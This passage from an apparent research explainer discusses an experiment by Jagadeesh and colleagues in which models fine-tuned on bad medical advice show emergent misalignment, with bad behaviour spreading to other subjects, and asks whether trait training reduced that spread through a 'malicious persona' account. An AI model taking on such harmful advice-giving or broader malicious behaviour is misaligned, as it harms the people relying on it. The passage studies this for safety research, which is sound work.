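Both models became much worse at giving medical advice, as the data had trained them to. The model with trait training declined far less on the three broader tests, so the bad behaviour spread less to other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not report refusal rates for this experiment, so its results apply more directly to emergent misalignment than to lost refusals.

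In the persona account, trait training could have helped by making a malicious persona rarer before the medical fine-tuning. That alone would probably not be enough, because even an extremely rare persona took over quickly in the earlier Bayesian example. Trait training may instead have weakened the link between bad medical advice and bad behaviour elsewhere, so that learning to give bad advice no longer favoured behaving badly in other areas.

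The experiment can't show that the traits were responsible, because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make aligned behaviour more persistent. A model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning would have been a fairer comparison. They had trained one and used it in their main tests, but not in this one.
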